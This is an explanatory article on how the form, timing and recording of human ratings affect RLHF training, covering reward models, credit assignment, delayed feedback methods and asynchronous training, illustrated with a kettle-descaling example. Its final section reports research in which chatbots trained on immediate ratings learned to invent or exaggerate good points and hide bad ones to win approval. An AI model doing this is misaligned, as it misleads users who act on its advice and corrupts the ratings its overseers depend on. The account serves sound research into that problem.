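# How the timing and recording of human ratings shape the training and oversight of AI systems

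## How does a human rating become a training signal?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate what an AI system does, and training pushes the system towards behaviour that people would rate highly. Developers use it when nobody can write a formula for good work, as with a clear explanation or an engaging story. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and systems that play Atari video games this way. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the ideas behind RLHF to earlier work in economics, philosophy and optimal control.

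A rating is any human judgement of an AI system's behaviour, whether a score, a thumbs up or down, or a choice between two outputs. The rater may be a paid annotator, an expert or an ordinary user. Developers use ratings to train systems and to check them. Both uses depend heavily on circumstances that the rating alone does not include, such as how long after the behaviour the rater judged it and what the rater knew by then.

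Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to get limescale out of a kettle, and the chatbot writes two answers. Answer A gives quantities of vinegar and water and includes an instruction to rinse the kettle afterwards. Answer B is longer and friendlier but leaves out the rinsing. A rater reads both and clicks A.

### Forms of rating

That click is a pairwise preference. It records only which of two outputs the rater judged better. The rater could instead have scored each answer separately, giving, say, 4 out of 5 to A and 3 to B. (A thumbs up or down is a score with two values.) Or the rater could have scored each answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria that often have weights.

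Training usually uses pairwise preferences. Christiano and colleagues chose them because people found comparisons easier to give than absolute scores in some domains, and the comparisons were equally useful for learning. However, preferences only show how answers compare with each other. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that the preferred answer need not be correct, since all the answers shown may be wrong.

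In practice, developers mix these forms. Many interfaces collect a graded preference, either on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or on an eight-point scale that makes raters favor one answer, and developers commonly reduce the grade to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. Developers can also turn scores into preferences by pairing the highest-scored answer to a prompt with a randomly picked lower-scored one. *The urban right to AI* (2026) describes a hybrid in which raters saw two images side by side and moved a slider between -1 and +1 for each of three criteria. The full list had six, but showing them all at once tired people out.

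Ouyang and colleagues collected ratings differently for evaluation and for training. For evaluation, raters gave each output an overall quality score from 1 to 7 and answered eleven yes/no questions, such as whether the output made up facts or gave harmful advice. For training, raters ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and the team converted each ranking into a preference for every pair of answers. Four answers yield 6 pairs and nine yield 36. All 36 preferences come from one person in one sitting, so a misreading of the prompt would affect all of them.

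### From the rating to a reward

A learning system's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action or output. In a chatbot, the policy amounts to the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. The reward is the number that training pushes the system to increase.

People cannot supply that number directly, because reinforcement learning may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to rate. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict how people would rate new outputs. Ouyang and colleagues built theirs from a language model by removing its final layer, which produces words, and training the rest to output a single number for a prompt and an answer.

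The link between a click and that number is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers A to B. On the right, $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards of the two answers, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 0.5. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

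Say the reward model gives A a reward of 1.2 and B a reward of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and the formula gives 1/(1 + e^-0.8), or about 0.69, so the model predicts that raters will pick A 69% of the time. The rater picked A, and the error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that choice, which is 0.37. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to shrink the error. This pushes A's reward up and B's reward down with equal strength, in proportion to the 0.31 probability the model gave to the other outcome.

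If the rater had clicked B by mistake, the error would have been 1.17, and the push would have been 0.69 in the wrong direction, more than twice as strong as the push from the correct click. Surprising ratings move a reward model more than expected ones do, whether the surprise comes from an insight or a slip. Christiano and colleagues reduced this effect by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, so the model never predicts any choice with more than 95% confidence.

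The 69% depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so rewards of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same result. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues set it by shifting all rewards so that answers written by their raters averaged zero.

The formula also leaves out how strongly the rater preferred one output, so a click on A counts the same whether A was far better or barely better. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) illustrates why this can matter with a system that must choose between a safe, mediocre action and a risky one that usually turns out well but occasionally ends in catastrophe. If people strongly prefer the good outcome to the mediocre one, the risk may be worth taking, but if their preference is slight, the safe action may be right. A reward model trained with ordinary RLHF does learn score gaps of different sizes between outputs,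 but it has to infer them from which outputs raters chose across many separate comparisons.

### From the reward to a changed policy

The next stage trains the chatbot itself, which is called the policy. The policy writes answers to a prompt, the reward model assigns each answer a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make higher-reward answers slightly more likely and lower-reward answers slightly less likely. Training repeats this adjustment, called a policy update, over many thousands of prompts. The rater's click on A influences this stage only through the reward model's parameters.

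"Better" here means better than expected, as measured by the advantage, which is the reward an output received minus the expected reward for that prompt. One simple estimate of the expected reward is the average over several answers to the same prompt. If the chatbot writes four answers about the kettle and they receive rewards of 1.2, 0.4, 0.1 and -0.5, the average is 0.3 and the advantages are 0.9, 0.1, -0.2 and -0.8. The update makes the first two answers more likely and the other two less likely. The second answer is B from the earlier comparison. It lost to A, but it still becomes slightly more likely because its reward is above the average.

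In symbols, the basic form of the update to the policy's parameters $\theta$ is

$$\Delta\theta \propto \text{advantage} \times \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives to answer $y$ for prompt $x$. The second factor is the direction in parameter space that makes the answer more probable. The advantage sets the size of the step and, when negative, reverses it. Ouyang and colleagues used a more elaborate algorithm in which a further network, the value function, predicts the expected reward. They also subtracted a penalty from the reward when the policy strayed from the model they had started with, since a policy that strays far enough can find outputs that the reward model overrates.

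In the simplest version, every word of an answer shares the same advantage. The rater may have chosen A only for its line about rinsing, yet the update also reinforces the opening pleasantries. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier action or part of an output a rating refers to. The same problem arises with robots. Christiano and colleagues showed raters clips of one to two seconds, and the reward model had to learn from many comparisons which moments in a clip had earned the preference. A whole conversation or long task contains far more moments that could explain a rating than a clip that short.

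### Four different times

The kettle rating involves four moments: the chatbot writes the answers, the rater forms a judgement, a person or system records it, and training uses the record. A simple diagram of RLHF would merge these moments into one.

In the 2017 experiments, acting, rating and fitting the reward model all happened at the same time, and raters took three to five seconds on an average comparison. The gaps between these steps are longer in modern data collection. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses votes from people who had asked two anonymous models to build a website, and keeps a vote only if the person spent between one and ten minutes using the results. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of answers from 17 models that were popular in August 2024. They published the data in March 2025, and anyone can train on it for years to come.

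The moment of judgement is the hardest to pin down. Software can log when a rater clicks, but the rater may have decided earlier, after reading only the first sentence of A. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) comes closer by recording which words the rater's mouse passed over and for how long. Raters can also use only what they know when they judge, and the person who clicked A had not watched anyone descale a kettle. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because answering it took too much guesswork about how people would use the output.

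A delay between recording ratings and training on them can make the ratings less useful, because the model changes in the meantime. Lambert describes a typical contract in which a vendor delivers preference data in weekly batches over six weeks. Developers want ratings of outputs from the current model or a closely related one, since each model writes differently, but by the time a batch is ready for use, a newer model may have replaced the one that wrote the answers. Lambert also notes in *Lecture 8* that raters' preferences drift during and after labelling, which is awkward for a method that collects a label once and trains on it repeatedly.

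### What the record holds

Christiano and colleagues stored each judgement as a triple containing the first clip, the second clip, and which one the rater preferred. They did not add a judgement to the database if the rater could not compare the clips. The triple is a bare label, which is enough for the Bradley-Terry formula, but a full record of the kettle rating could hold much more.

| Field | Entry for the kettle rating | In a bare label? |
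|---|---|---|
| Item | The prompt and both answers | Yes |
| Preference | A | Yes |
| Strength | Slightly better | No |
| Model version | Checkpoint of 3 March | No |
| Rater | No. 417, paid annotator | No |
| Times | Answers written 3 March, rating recorded 9 March at 14:40 | No |
| Time taken | 52 seconds | No |
| Criteria | Completeness: A 5, B 2. Friendliness: A 3, B 5 | No |
| Reasons | "B never says to rinse" | No |

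Existing datasets record different details about each rating. *DICES Dataset* (2023), a collection of safety ratings of chatbot conversations, identifies each rater by a number and gives their gender, age group and ethnic group. Part of the collection also has a time stamp for each response and the time taken in milliseconds, which the dataset's makers used as one signal of careless work. Wang and colleagues asked three to five people to rate each pair of answers on a six-step scale and to justify their choice in a sentence or two.

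Some fields are useful only in combination. Kaufmann and colleagues treat a fast response as a hint of a strong preference, but response time also depends on the person and the difficulty of the task, so it means little without a rater ID that allows comparison within one person's work. Fields also vary widely in how much rater time they take to collect. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), raters took just under a minute to judge each item and the interface logged the timing automatically, whereas having raters explain their thinking aloud afterwards took about five times as long.

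Developers often condense detailed rating records, so the training signal can contain less information than the original record. Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings of each pair of answers that agreed most closely, averaged them and rounded the result. If five raters give -2, -2, -1, +1 and +2, where negative numbers favour the first answer, the final value is -2, and the ratings from the two people who preferred the second answer are discarded.

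The fuller record also helps people judge how good the ratings are. Inter-rater agreement is how often different raters give the same item the same rating. It was about 73% for the people who rated InstructGPT's training data. Test-retest consistency is how often one rater gives the same item the same rating on a later occasion, and calculating it requires rater IDs and dates. Validity is whether a rating measures what its users want to measure. If all the raters preferred answer B for its friendliness, and preferred it again a month later, they would score perfectly on agreement and consistency, but their ratings would still be a poor measure of whether the advice works for cleaning a kettle.

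## What happens when ratings arrive late?

A human rating can arrive half a second or several weeks after the AI behaviour it applies to. When the delay is a fraction of a second, the main difficulty is working out which action the rater meant. When it is a few seconds, a robot can get into serious trouble before anyone objects. When it is minutes or weeks, training may continue before the rating arrives, so the rating applies to a model that developers have already replaced.

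### Reaction time

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) puts the delay between an event and a person's rating of it at about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. This delay matters when someone uses a button to rate a moving robot, though not when they compare two finished answers. The robot in the paper's experiments chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so it made roughly 6 to 24 more decisions before a rating arrived.

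TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) is an early method for learning from human ratings. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, had people watch a game-playing system and press one key for good behaviour and another for bad. From these ratings the system learns a model, $\hat{H}(s,a)$, that predicts how people would rate action $a$ in situation $s$, and it picks the action with the highest predicted rating. In Tetris the system placed less than one piece per second, so raters could judge each placement before the next. But in Mountain Car, where a car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to reach the top, the system acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to rate single actions.

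Knox and Stone dealt with this by dividing the credit for each rating among recent actions. They started from a probability distribution $f$ over how long raters take to respond. An action's share of the credit is the probability that the rating was meant for it:

$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx$$

Here the action began $t_i$ seconds before the rating and ended $t_{i-1}$ seconds before it, and the shares of credit add up to 1. For Mountain Car, the delay distribution $f$ was uniform between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. If a key press comes at the end of a 150-millisecond step, that step gets no credit because nobody could have reacted so quickly. The three steps before it get 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375, starting with the most recent.

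Nineteen people trained Mountain Car systems this way. Over 20 attempts at the hill, their systems did better on average than two versions of a standard algorithm that learned from the game's own score. The systems trained by the five worst raters did somewhat worse than the better of those two versions. Knox and Stone did not report results for a version of TAMER that ignored the delay, so it is hard to tell how much spreading credit contributed.

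Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, replaced the simple model inside TAMER with a neural network and trained it to play an Atari bowling game from screen images. They also changed how a rating affects the predictions. TAMER compares the rating with the weighted average of the predictions for recent steps. Suppose two steps share the credit equally, the model predicts ratings of 1.5 and 0.5 for them, and the actual rating is 1. The average is already right, so TAMER changes nothing. Deep TAMER computes a separate error for each step:

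$$\ell = w\,[\hat{H}(s,a) - h]^2$$

where $h$ is the rating and $w$ is the step's share of the credit. In the example, this lowers the first prediction and raises the second until both approach 1. Deep TAMER also stores each rating together with the steps it might refer to and trains on them repeatedly. This helps because raters pressed a key only about once every 25 steps.

The choice of delay distribution mattered a lot. Warnell and colleagues compared a uniform distribution reaching back four seconds with a narrower one, suggested by Knox and Stone, that puts most of its weight on the first second. The uniform distribution produced agents that bowled better, probably because raters waited to see how many pins fell and so pressed the key two to four seconds after the throw or spin they were judging. The narrow distribution gives delays longer than two seconds only about a 1% chance, while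 the uniform one gives them slightly more than half. The two groups had only nine and eight raters and played a single game, but the explanation is convincing. Waiting to see a result can delay a rating much longer than reaction time alone.

However, a wide window spreads each rating over many steps in which the system did nothing important. The game ran at about 20 steps per second, so the uniform distribution spread each rating over about 76 steps. Training had to combine many ratings to separate the useful steps from the rest. This happened within 15 minutes, after which six of the nine systems bowled better than the people who had trained them.

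MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) around their finding that ratings depend on how the learner has recently been behaving. Its real-time version handles delay with a fixed lag of $d$ steps instead of a distribution of delays. When a rating arrives, the most recent action that can receive credit is the one from $d$ steps earlier. On the robot, $d$ was 6, or 0.198 seconds, which is close to the fastest human reaction time.

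An eligibility trace covers slower reactions. It is a running total of the changes to the policy's parameters that would make recent actions more likely, and it fades a little at each step:

$$e \leftarrow \lambda e + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{t-d} \mid s_{t-d}), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha f e$$

Here $f$ is the rating, $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $\lambda$ controls how quickly the trace fades. For ordinary ratings of +1 and -1, MacGlashan and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.95. An action's credit halves with every 0.45 seconds between the action and the rating, so if a rater takes 0.8 seconds to respond, the intended action still gets about 29% of full credit.

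The rater also had a +4 button with $\lambda$ set to 0.9999, which gives an action from two minutes earlier about 70% of full credit and so suited praise for a whole sequence of actions. In one test, the rater used a pink ball to lure the robot to a cylinder and pressed +4 when it arrived. Afterwards, the robot went to the cylinder without being lured. The rater's choice of button set how far back the praise reached, which the system could not have worked out from the timing alone. The evidence comes from one robot and one rater, who was also one of the researchers. The researchers also tried TAMER on the same robot, and it failed to learn two of the five behaviours. One was the lure test, which the researchers had expected it to fail because TAMER cannot reinforce a long history of actions. The other was moving back and forth between the ball and the cylinder, where TAMER forgot part of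 what it had learned about the ball while learning about the cylinder. The researchers attributed the forgetting to TAMER treating each rating as a value to predict, so that a new rating can overwrite an older one from a similar situation. Neither failure shows which method works better with ordinary reaction times.

All these methods assign a rating to earlier events, but raters sometimes speak before the event they are rating. Knierim, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning*, recorded one person who said "yes" and "no" while demonstrating three Atari games. The person was sometimes reacting to a recent event and sometimes anticipating one, so the researchers matched each word with the half-second on either side of it. Because this person controlled the game and knew what was coming, early ratings may have been more common than they would be from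 an observer. Still, TAMER and COACH would attach an early "yes" to whatever happened before it.

Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, simulated what happens when a learner makes no allowance for delay. In a small maze, a program played the part of the rater, giving +1 when the system moved closer to the goal and -1 when it did not. The rating arrived 0, 1 or 2 steps late with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. A learner that attaches every rating to the latest action therefore labels the wrong action 70% of the time. If the system steps towards the goal and then away from it, praise for the first step can arrive just in time to reward the second. (Some of these errors are harmless, because two good moves in a row deserve the same rating.)

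The team started with DQN, a standard algorithm that learned from the maze's own rewards, and then added the ratings to those rewards. Prompt ratings made it learn faster, but with delayed ratings it learned about as well as it had with no ratings.

The researchers' own method, DQN-TAMER, did better. It uses one model for the maze's rewards and another for the ratings, and gradually reduces the influence of the ratings. It also treats delays of 0, 1 and 2 steps as equally likely. They chose this incorrect assumption deliberately, because nobody would know the true probabilities in practice. Equal probabilities give the right action only a third of the credit, hardly more than the 30% it gets when a learner ignores delay, so keeping the ratings in a separate model probably explains part of the improvement. Assuming a fixed delay of one step would have credited the right action 60% of the time.

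### Interventions that come too late

In human-gated imitation learning, a system such as a self-driving car acts until the person supervising it takes over, and then learns to copy what the person did. The takeover is also a kind of rating, since it implies that the system had been doing badly.

Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, examined what happens when a person takes over from a system late. In their example, a robot drifts off its path towards a tree. If the person steps in just before the crash, the robot learns to avoid hitting trees but may not learn to stay on the path. These delays are often longer than a reaction time. In their experiments, experts sometimes failed to react in time and sometimes waited to see whether the system would recover. Zhu and colleagues also expect people to intervene later as a system improves and they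 come to trust it.

One experiment measured the effect of late takeovers on Humanoid, a simulated human-like body. People find it too difficult to control, so a well-trained policy acted as the expert and took over when the learner's recent errors added up to more than a set threshold. A higher threshold meant a later takeover. The standard method, HG-DAgger, received the same amount of expert data at three levels of delay. Its average reward was 4165 with low delay, 3714 with average delay and 3343 with high delay. Runs also ended early about three times as often with high delay as with low. Because the datasets were the same size, the difference must come from the content of the expert data and not the amount.

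Their solution, Learning from Delayed Intervention (LfDI), asks experts how late they were. Experts choose from four levels:

| Level | State of the system when the expert took over |
|---|---|
| 1 | It had made a minor mistake, such as a small deviation |
| 2 | It would crash within 10 steps, had slowed down a lot or had missed a clear opportunity |
| 3 | It would fail unless the expert acted immediately |
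| 4 | It had already crashed, or the expert could not save it |

Experts do not have to answer during the drive, and can label all their takeovers at the end.

These levels let researchers compare some stretches of driving. If an expert took over at level 3, the errors in the preceding stretch must have added up to at least that level. If another stretch passed without a takeover while the expert was intervening at level 2, its errors must have stayed below level 2, so the first stretch was worse. But a stretch without a takeover at level 3 cannot be ranked against one that led to a takeover at level 1, because the expert was letting more errors pass at level 3 and that stretch might contain more of them. Zhu and colleagues put only the valid comparisons into the Bradley-Terry formula, with costs in place of rewards, to get a model that estimates the cost of any action in any situation. The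 policy then learns to copy the experts and to avoid high-cost actions, including in situations that no expert corrected.

The tests involved human experts and three simulated driving tasks. The main safety measure was the termination rate, the share of runs in which the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

| Method | Highway | Roundabout | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger: copy the expert's corrections | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
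| EIL: also treat non-intervention as approval | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| LfDI: use the expert's lateness labels | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.40 |

In Highway, LfDI cut the termination rate from 0.85 to 0.34, and the car travelled almost twice as far, though slightly more slowly. The accuracy of the lateness labels also mattered. Before each drive, the researchers gave experts a target level of lateness as guidance. When they trained with this target instead of the level the expert reported, the termination rate rose to 0.58, which was still much lower than the 0.85 without labels.

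However, the labels do not account for the whole improvement. LfDI also learned from extra runs without an expert, and the rate was 0.50 when Zhu and colleagues left those runs out. Highway had the most takeovers, over 2,200, and the gains on the other two tasks were smaller.

EIL (Expert Intervention Learning), an earlier method by Spencer and colleagues, treats the moments just before a takeover as bad and moments without a takeover as good. This relies on experts reacting immediately. When an expert reacts late, training counts the start of the mistake as good driving. On Highway, the EIL car was the fastest, and every run ended in termination.

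A longer "bad" period does not solve the problem, because it also penalises harmless actions that came before a takeover. Zhu and colleagues tried labelling all of the previous 30 steps as bad, and it worked poorly. The results in the table come from a more cautious version that labelled only steps outside those 30 as good. This version did slightly better than HG-DAgger on the other two driving tasks, so treating silence as approval is not always harmful. Whether it does harm depends on how much goes wrong before experts step in.

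TAMER avoids this risk by not updating when the rater is silent. Knox and Stone reasoned that the rater may have stopped paying attention or quit because the system was already good enough. The same caution applies to chatbots, since a user who has not clicked the thumbs down may not have found the mistake yet.

### Ratings that return after the model has changed

A language model can go through many policy updates while a rating is pending. *Retroactive Advantage Correction* (Raj, 2026) gives programs that test generated code, large AI judges and people who review difficult cases as examples of slow raters. A quick automatic scorer can supply a provisional reward so that training continues. Developers then have to decide what to do when the slower, better rating arrives.

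Developers could discard a late rating. Training then relies on the provisional reward alone, and the policy learns any consistent error in the quick scorer. If the scorer overvalues friendliness, for instance, the chatbot will become friendlier at the expense of accuracy, even though human reviewers noticed the problem a few minutes later. Developers could also pause training until every rating has arrived, but then expensive hardware sits idle.

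Retroactive Advantage Correction (RAC) offers a third option. It lets training continue and adds the difference between the two scores to a later update:

$$\delta = w(\Delta)\;\alpha\;\rho\;(r_{\text{slow}} - r_{\text{fast}})$$

Here $r_{\text{fast}}$ is the provisional reward, $r_{\text{slow}}$ is the late one and $\alpha$ is an overall strength, normally 1. The factor $w(\Delta)$ shrinks slowly with the number of updates $\Delta$ that have passed, and Raj sets it to $e^{-\Delta/1000}$. The importance ratio $\rho$ is the probability that the current policy would produce the output, divided by the probability under the policy that produced it, capped at 1. It reduces the correction for outputs that the current policy has become less likely to produce.

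Suppose the quick scorer gave the kettle answer 0.4, a human reviewer's score of 1.0 arrived 25 updates later, and the policy is now 0.9 times as likely to write that answer. RAC adds a correction of 0.975 × 1 × 0.9 × (1.0 - 0.4), or about 0.53, to the advantage in the next update.

Raj proves that, under certain conditions, these corrections add up on average to what on-time ratings would have contributed. If some of the weight is missing, because ratings never arrive or the age factor shrinks them, the total falls short by the same proportion. In a test where the weights added up to 0.85, the shortfall was 15%, as predicted.

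The main results come from a tiny simulated problem with three situations and two possible actions. Raj knew the true rewards and so could measure how far each learned policy was from the best one. The simulation had two slow sources of ratings, with an average delay of 25 updates.

| Response to late ratings | Remaining error | Reduction in error | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 0.045 | None | 1× |
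| Wait for them | 0.0017 | 27.1-fold | 26× |
| Correct for them with RAC | 0.0009 | 47.9-fold | 1× |

RAC looks more accurate than waiting, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily (20.9 to 151.3 for RAC and 20.3 to 98.7 for waiting). RAC's clearer advantage is that it got a similar or better result without the extra running time.

There are several reasons not to expect a 47.9-fold improvement in practice. The average reduction was about 18-fold across random problems of the same tiny size, and it fell to 4.65-fold with 20 situations and eight actions. The late ratings in the simulation were also correct by design, whereas real reviewers make mistakes. Finally, Raj fixed $\rho$ at 1, which amounts to treating the old and current policies as identical, so the headline test did not cover the part of the formula meant to handle a changed policy.

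Raj also tried the correction on 500 real chatbot answers, without training a model on the results, to see how closely the corrected advantages matched those that on-time ratings would have produced. The similarity in direction rose from -0.22 to between 0.58 and 0.73, where 1 is a perfect match. The size of the error fell by a factor of 1.38 with a constant delay of five steps, but barely changed when delays varied. The test applied each late correction to whichever answer was being processed when the rating arrived, not to the answer the reviewer had judged, so individual answers can get the wrong credit even if the totals balance over a long run. RAC has not yet been tested in a full training run with a language model, which Raj names as the next step.

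### Training on an older model's answers

A rating can also be out of date because the answer itself is old. In ordinary RLHF, the policy generates no new answers until training has used the previous batch. Lambert points out that one very long answer can hold up the whole batch. Asynchronous RLHF removes the wait by having some machines generate answers while others train, so training always uses answers from a slightly older policy.

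*Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a model can learn from older data. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model 40% faster than with the ordinary method, with the same final performance. Of the algorithms they tried, online DPO, which trains the policy directly on preferences between its own answers, worked best with older data. Larger policies also handled older data better than smaller ones. Further changes to save computing time reduced performance.

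Asynchronous systems often correct for age with the same importance ratio that RAC uses. In the usual form, which *COPC* (2026) sets out, training calculates a ratio for each token (a word or part of a word) and limits how far that ratio can move the policy. A ratio for the whole answer is closer to the exact correction, but it can become extreme because it is the product of all the token ratios. If the current policy makes each of 500 tokens 1% more likely than the old one did, the ratio for the answer is about 145. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) starts from this whole-answer ratio and explores ways to control its variance, since a few answers with huge ratios could otherwise dominate an update.

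Another approach is to limit the age of the answers. *DORA* (2026) describes training on an answer only if the policy that wrote it is at most $K$ versions old. *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) describes a stricter design that writes answers and trains at the same time but uses only answers from the current version of the policy.

Age in versions is a crude measure, however, since some updates change a policy much more than others. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, trained small Llama models with rewards from automatic checks. They varied the number of updates between refreshes of the policy that writes the answers, and the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. The largest safe learning rate was roughly inversely proportional to the number of updates between refreshes, so a developer who refreshes half as often needs to roughly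 halve the learning rate.

Training runs outside the safe range could improve for a while before their rewards suddenly collapsed. Lowering the learning rate sometimes only delayed the collapse, and halving it roughly doubled the number of updates before the collapse. So a long period of rising rewards is weak evidence that training on old answers is safe.

A long answer can begin under one version of the policy and end under another, so the system in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) stores the policy version and log-probability for every token. Without the old probabilities, developers would need to have kept the old model and run it again to calculate the ratio.

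The answers in these experiments were usually a few updates old. When human ratings arrive in weekly batches, the rated answers can be far older, and the corrections help much less. If training ran for 5,000 updates while raters worked through a batch, RAC's age factor would reduce each correction to less than 1% of its full size.

A rater's preference for answer A over answer B still holds when the rating arrives late, and a reward model can learn from it. But the new policy may write answers unlike A or B. For example, it may now recommend citric acid for descaling a kettle, which the old model never mentioned. An importance ratio can change how much the old answers count, but it cannot show whether raters would approve of the new advice, so someone has to rate the new answers.

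### One score for a long output

Delay also occurs within a single output. The rater scores the kettle answer only after reading all of it, but the decisive line about rinsing may have come halfway through.

Many current systems still give every word the same advantage. One example is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the algorithm that Song and colleagues studied, which also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards:

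$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

In the earlier example, the best of the four kettle answers had an advantage of 0.9. Dividing that by the standard deviation of the four rewards, about 0.61, gives every token in the answer, including its greeting, an advantage of about 1.47. The version that Song and colleagues used also averages over the length of the answer, so each token in a 500-token answer has a tenth of the weight of a token in a 50-token answer. A useful line about rinsing therefore gets less reinforcement in a longer reply.

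This can still work with enough ratings. Greetings appear in good and bad answers alike, so their rewards and penalties tend to cancel out, whereas the rinsing instruction appears mostly in good ones. But learning this way is slow, and the rater knew from the start which part of the answer mattered.

A value function can spread the credit more precisely. It predicts the final score from an unfinished output, and training gives each part credit for how much it changed the prediction:

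$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

$V(s_t)$ is the predicted score before part $t$, $r_t$ is any reward that arrives at that point, and $\gamma$ sets the weight given to later rewards. Suppose $\gamma$ is 1 and the only reward is the final score of 1.2. The prediction is 0.3 before the chatbot writes anything, 0.5 after the quantities of vinegar and water, and 1.1 after the line about rinsing. The credit is then 0.2 for the quantities, 0.6 for the rinsing line and 0.1 for the ending. These add up to 0.9, the difference between the final score and the first prediction.

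This method is only as good as the predictions. *COPC* describes a common compromise, generalised advantage estimation, in which a setting $\lambda$ determines how much credit each part gets for later changes. With $\lambda$ at 0, the three parts of the kettle answer get 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, as above. With $\lambda$ at 1, they get 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1, because each part's own change is added to all the later ones. The higher setting relies less on accurate predictions, but it adds noise because the opening of an answer gets credit or blame for whatever follows.

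A third method is to learn a score for every step so that the total explains the rating. Christiano and colleagues did this with their short clips, and Zhu and colleagues with stretches of driving before a takeover. If the car drifts in many stretches that end in a takeover and drives steadily in many that do not, the model gradually learns to score drifting as worse.

The weakness of this method is that many different sets of step scores can produce the same totals. When Zhu and colleagues trained their cost model only on comparisons between stretches, the Highway termination rate reached 0.99. To determine the individual costs, they also added random errors of known size to expert actions and trained the model to give each altered action a cost equal to its error. With both kinds of training, the rate fell to 0.34.

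## Should people rate before or after they see the consequences?

The rater who preferred answer A in the kettle example had not tried either method, and so had to guess whether the vinegar would remove the limescale and whether the user would remember to rinse. Raters give an immediate rating at the end of an interaction, before anyone knows the consequences, so it is partly a prediction. They give a hindsight rating after seeing real or simulated consequences, so it needs less guesswork.

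Raters base these guesses on the chatbot's own answer, and training changes how the chatbot answers, so the errors don't cancel out over many ratings as random errors mostly would. A confident promise that the limescale will vanish in ten minutes raises the rater's expectations whether or not it is true. If the rating follows those expectations, training reinforces the promise. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe this as an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target. In their experiments, immediate ratings pushed chatbots towards "positive illusion", inventing or exaggerating good points and leaving out or playing down bad ones.

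### Foresight value and hindsight value

The argument starts from the utility that a user gets by acting on advice:

$$U = \sum_{t=k}^{k+N} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t; \theta)$$

The conversation ends at time $k$, and the user then acts for $N$ steps. At each step, $s_t$ is the state of the world, $a_t$ is what the user does, and $r$ is how good that is for someone with preferences $\theta$. As before, $\gamma$ sets the weight of later results, and here it is below 1. $EU(s_k, z_k)$ is the expected utility if the conversation leaves the world in state $s_k$ and the user in state of mind $z_k$, which includes all the user's beliefs.

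The user does not know the state of the world exactly. A customer who wants an 8K television may not know whether a particular model has that resolution. The foresight value averages over what the user believes:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s_k \sim b(\cdot \mid z_k)}\left[EU(s_k, z_k)\right]$$

The hindsight value averages over the estimates of a world model, which is an AI model that predicts what will happen:

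$$V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s_k \sim P^W(\cdot \mid z^W_k)}\left[EU(s_k, z_k)\right]$$

Here $b$ is the user's belief about the world, $P^W$ is the world model's estimate, and $z^W_k$ is the information available to the world model. The formulas differ only in whether they use the user's belief or the world model's estimate. The user's state of mind still affects the hindsight value, because it determines what the user buys or does next, but believing that a television has 8K resolution does not make its picture sharper.

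Suppose the right television is worth 1 to the customer and the wrong one is worth -1. The shop's listing does not give one television's resolution, but the chatbot says it is 8K. The customer becomes 95% sure and buys it. The foresight value is 0.95 - 0.05, or 0.90. A world model without access to the conversation might put the chance of 8K at only 20%, so the hindsight value would be 0.20 - 0.80, or -0.60. If the chatbot had instead recommended a television that really was 8K, and the customer had believed it just as firmly, the foresight value would still have been 0.90, so an immediate rating would be the same for the true answer and the false one.

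The world model does not have to be perfect for this to help. Liang and colleagues point out that if the world model's prompt leaves out the conversation, its errors do not depend on the chatbot's words, so the chatbot gains nothing by being more persuasive. This removes the incentive to mislead, but the errors can still do harm. If the world model wrongly predicted that most unlisted features were present, televisions with incomplete listings would get good ratings, and the chatbot would learn to recommend them.

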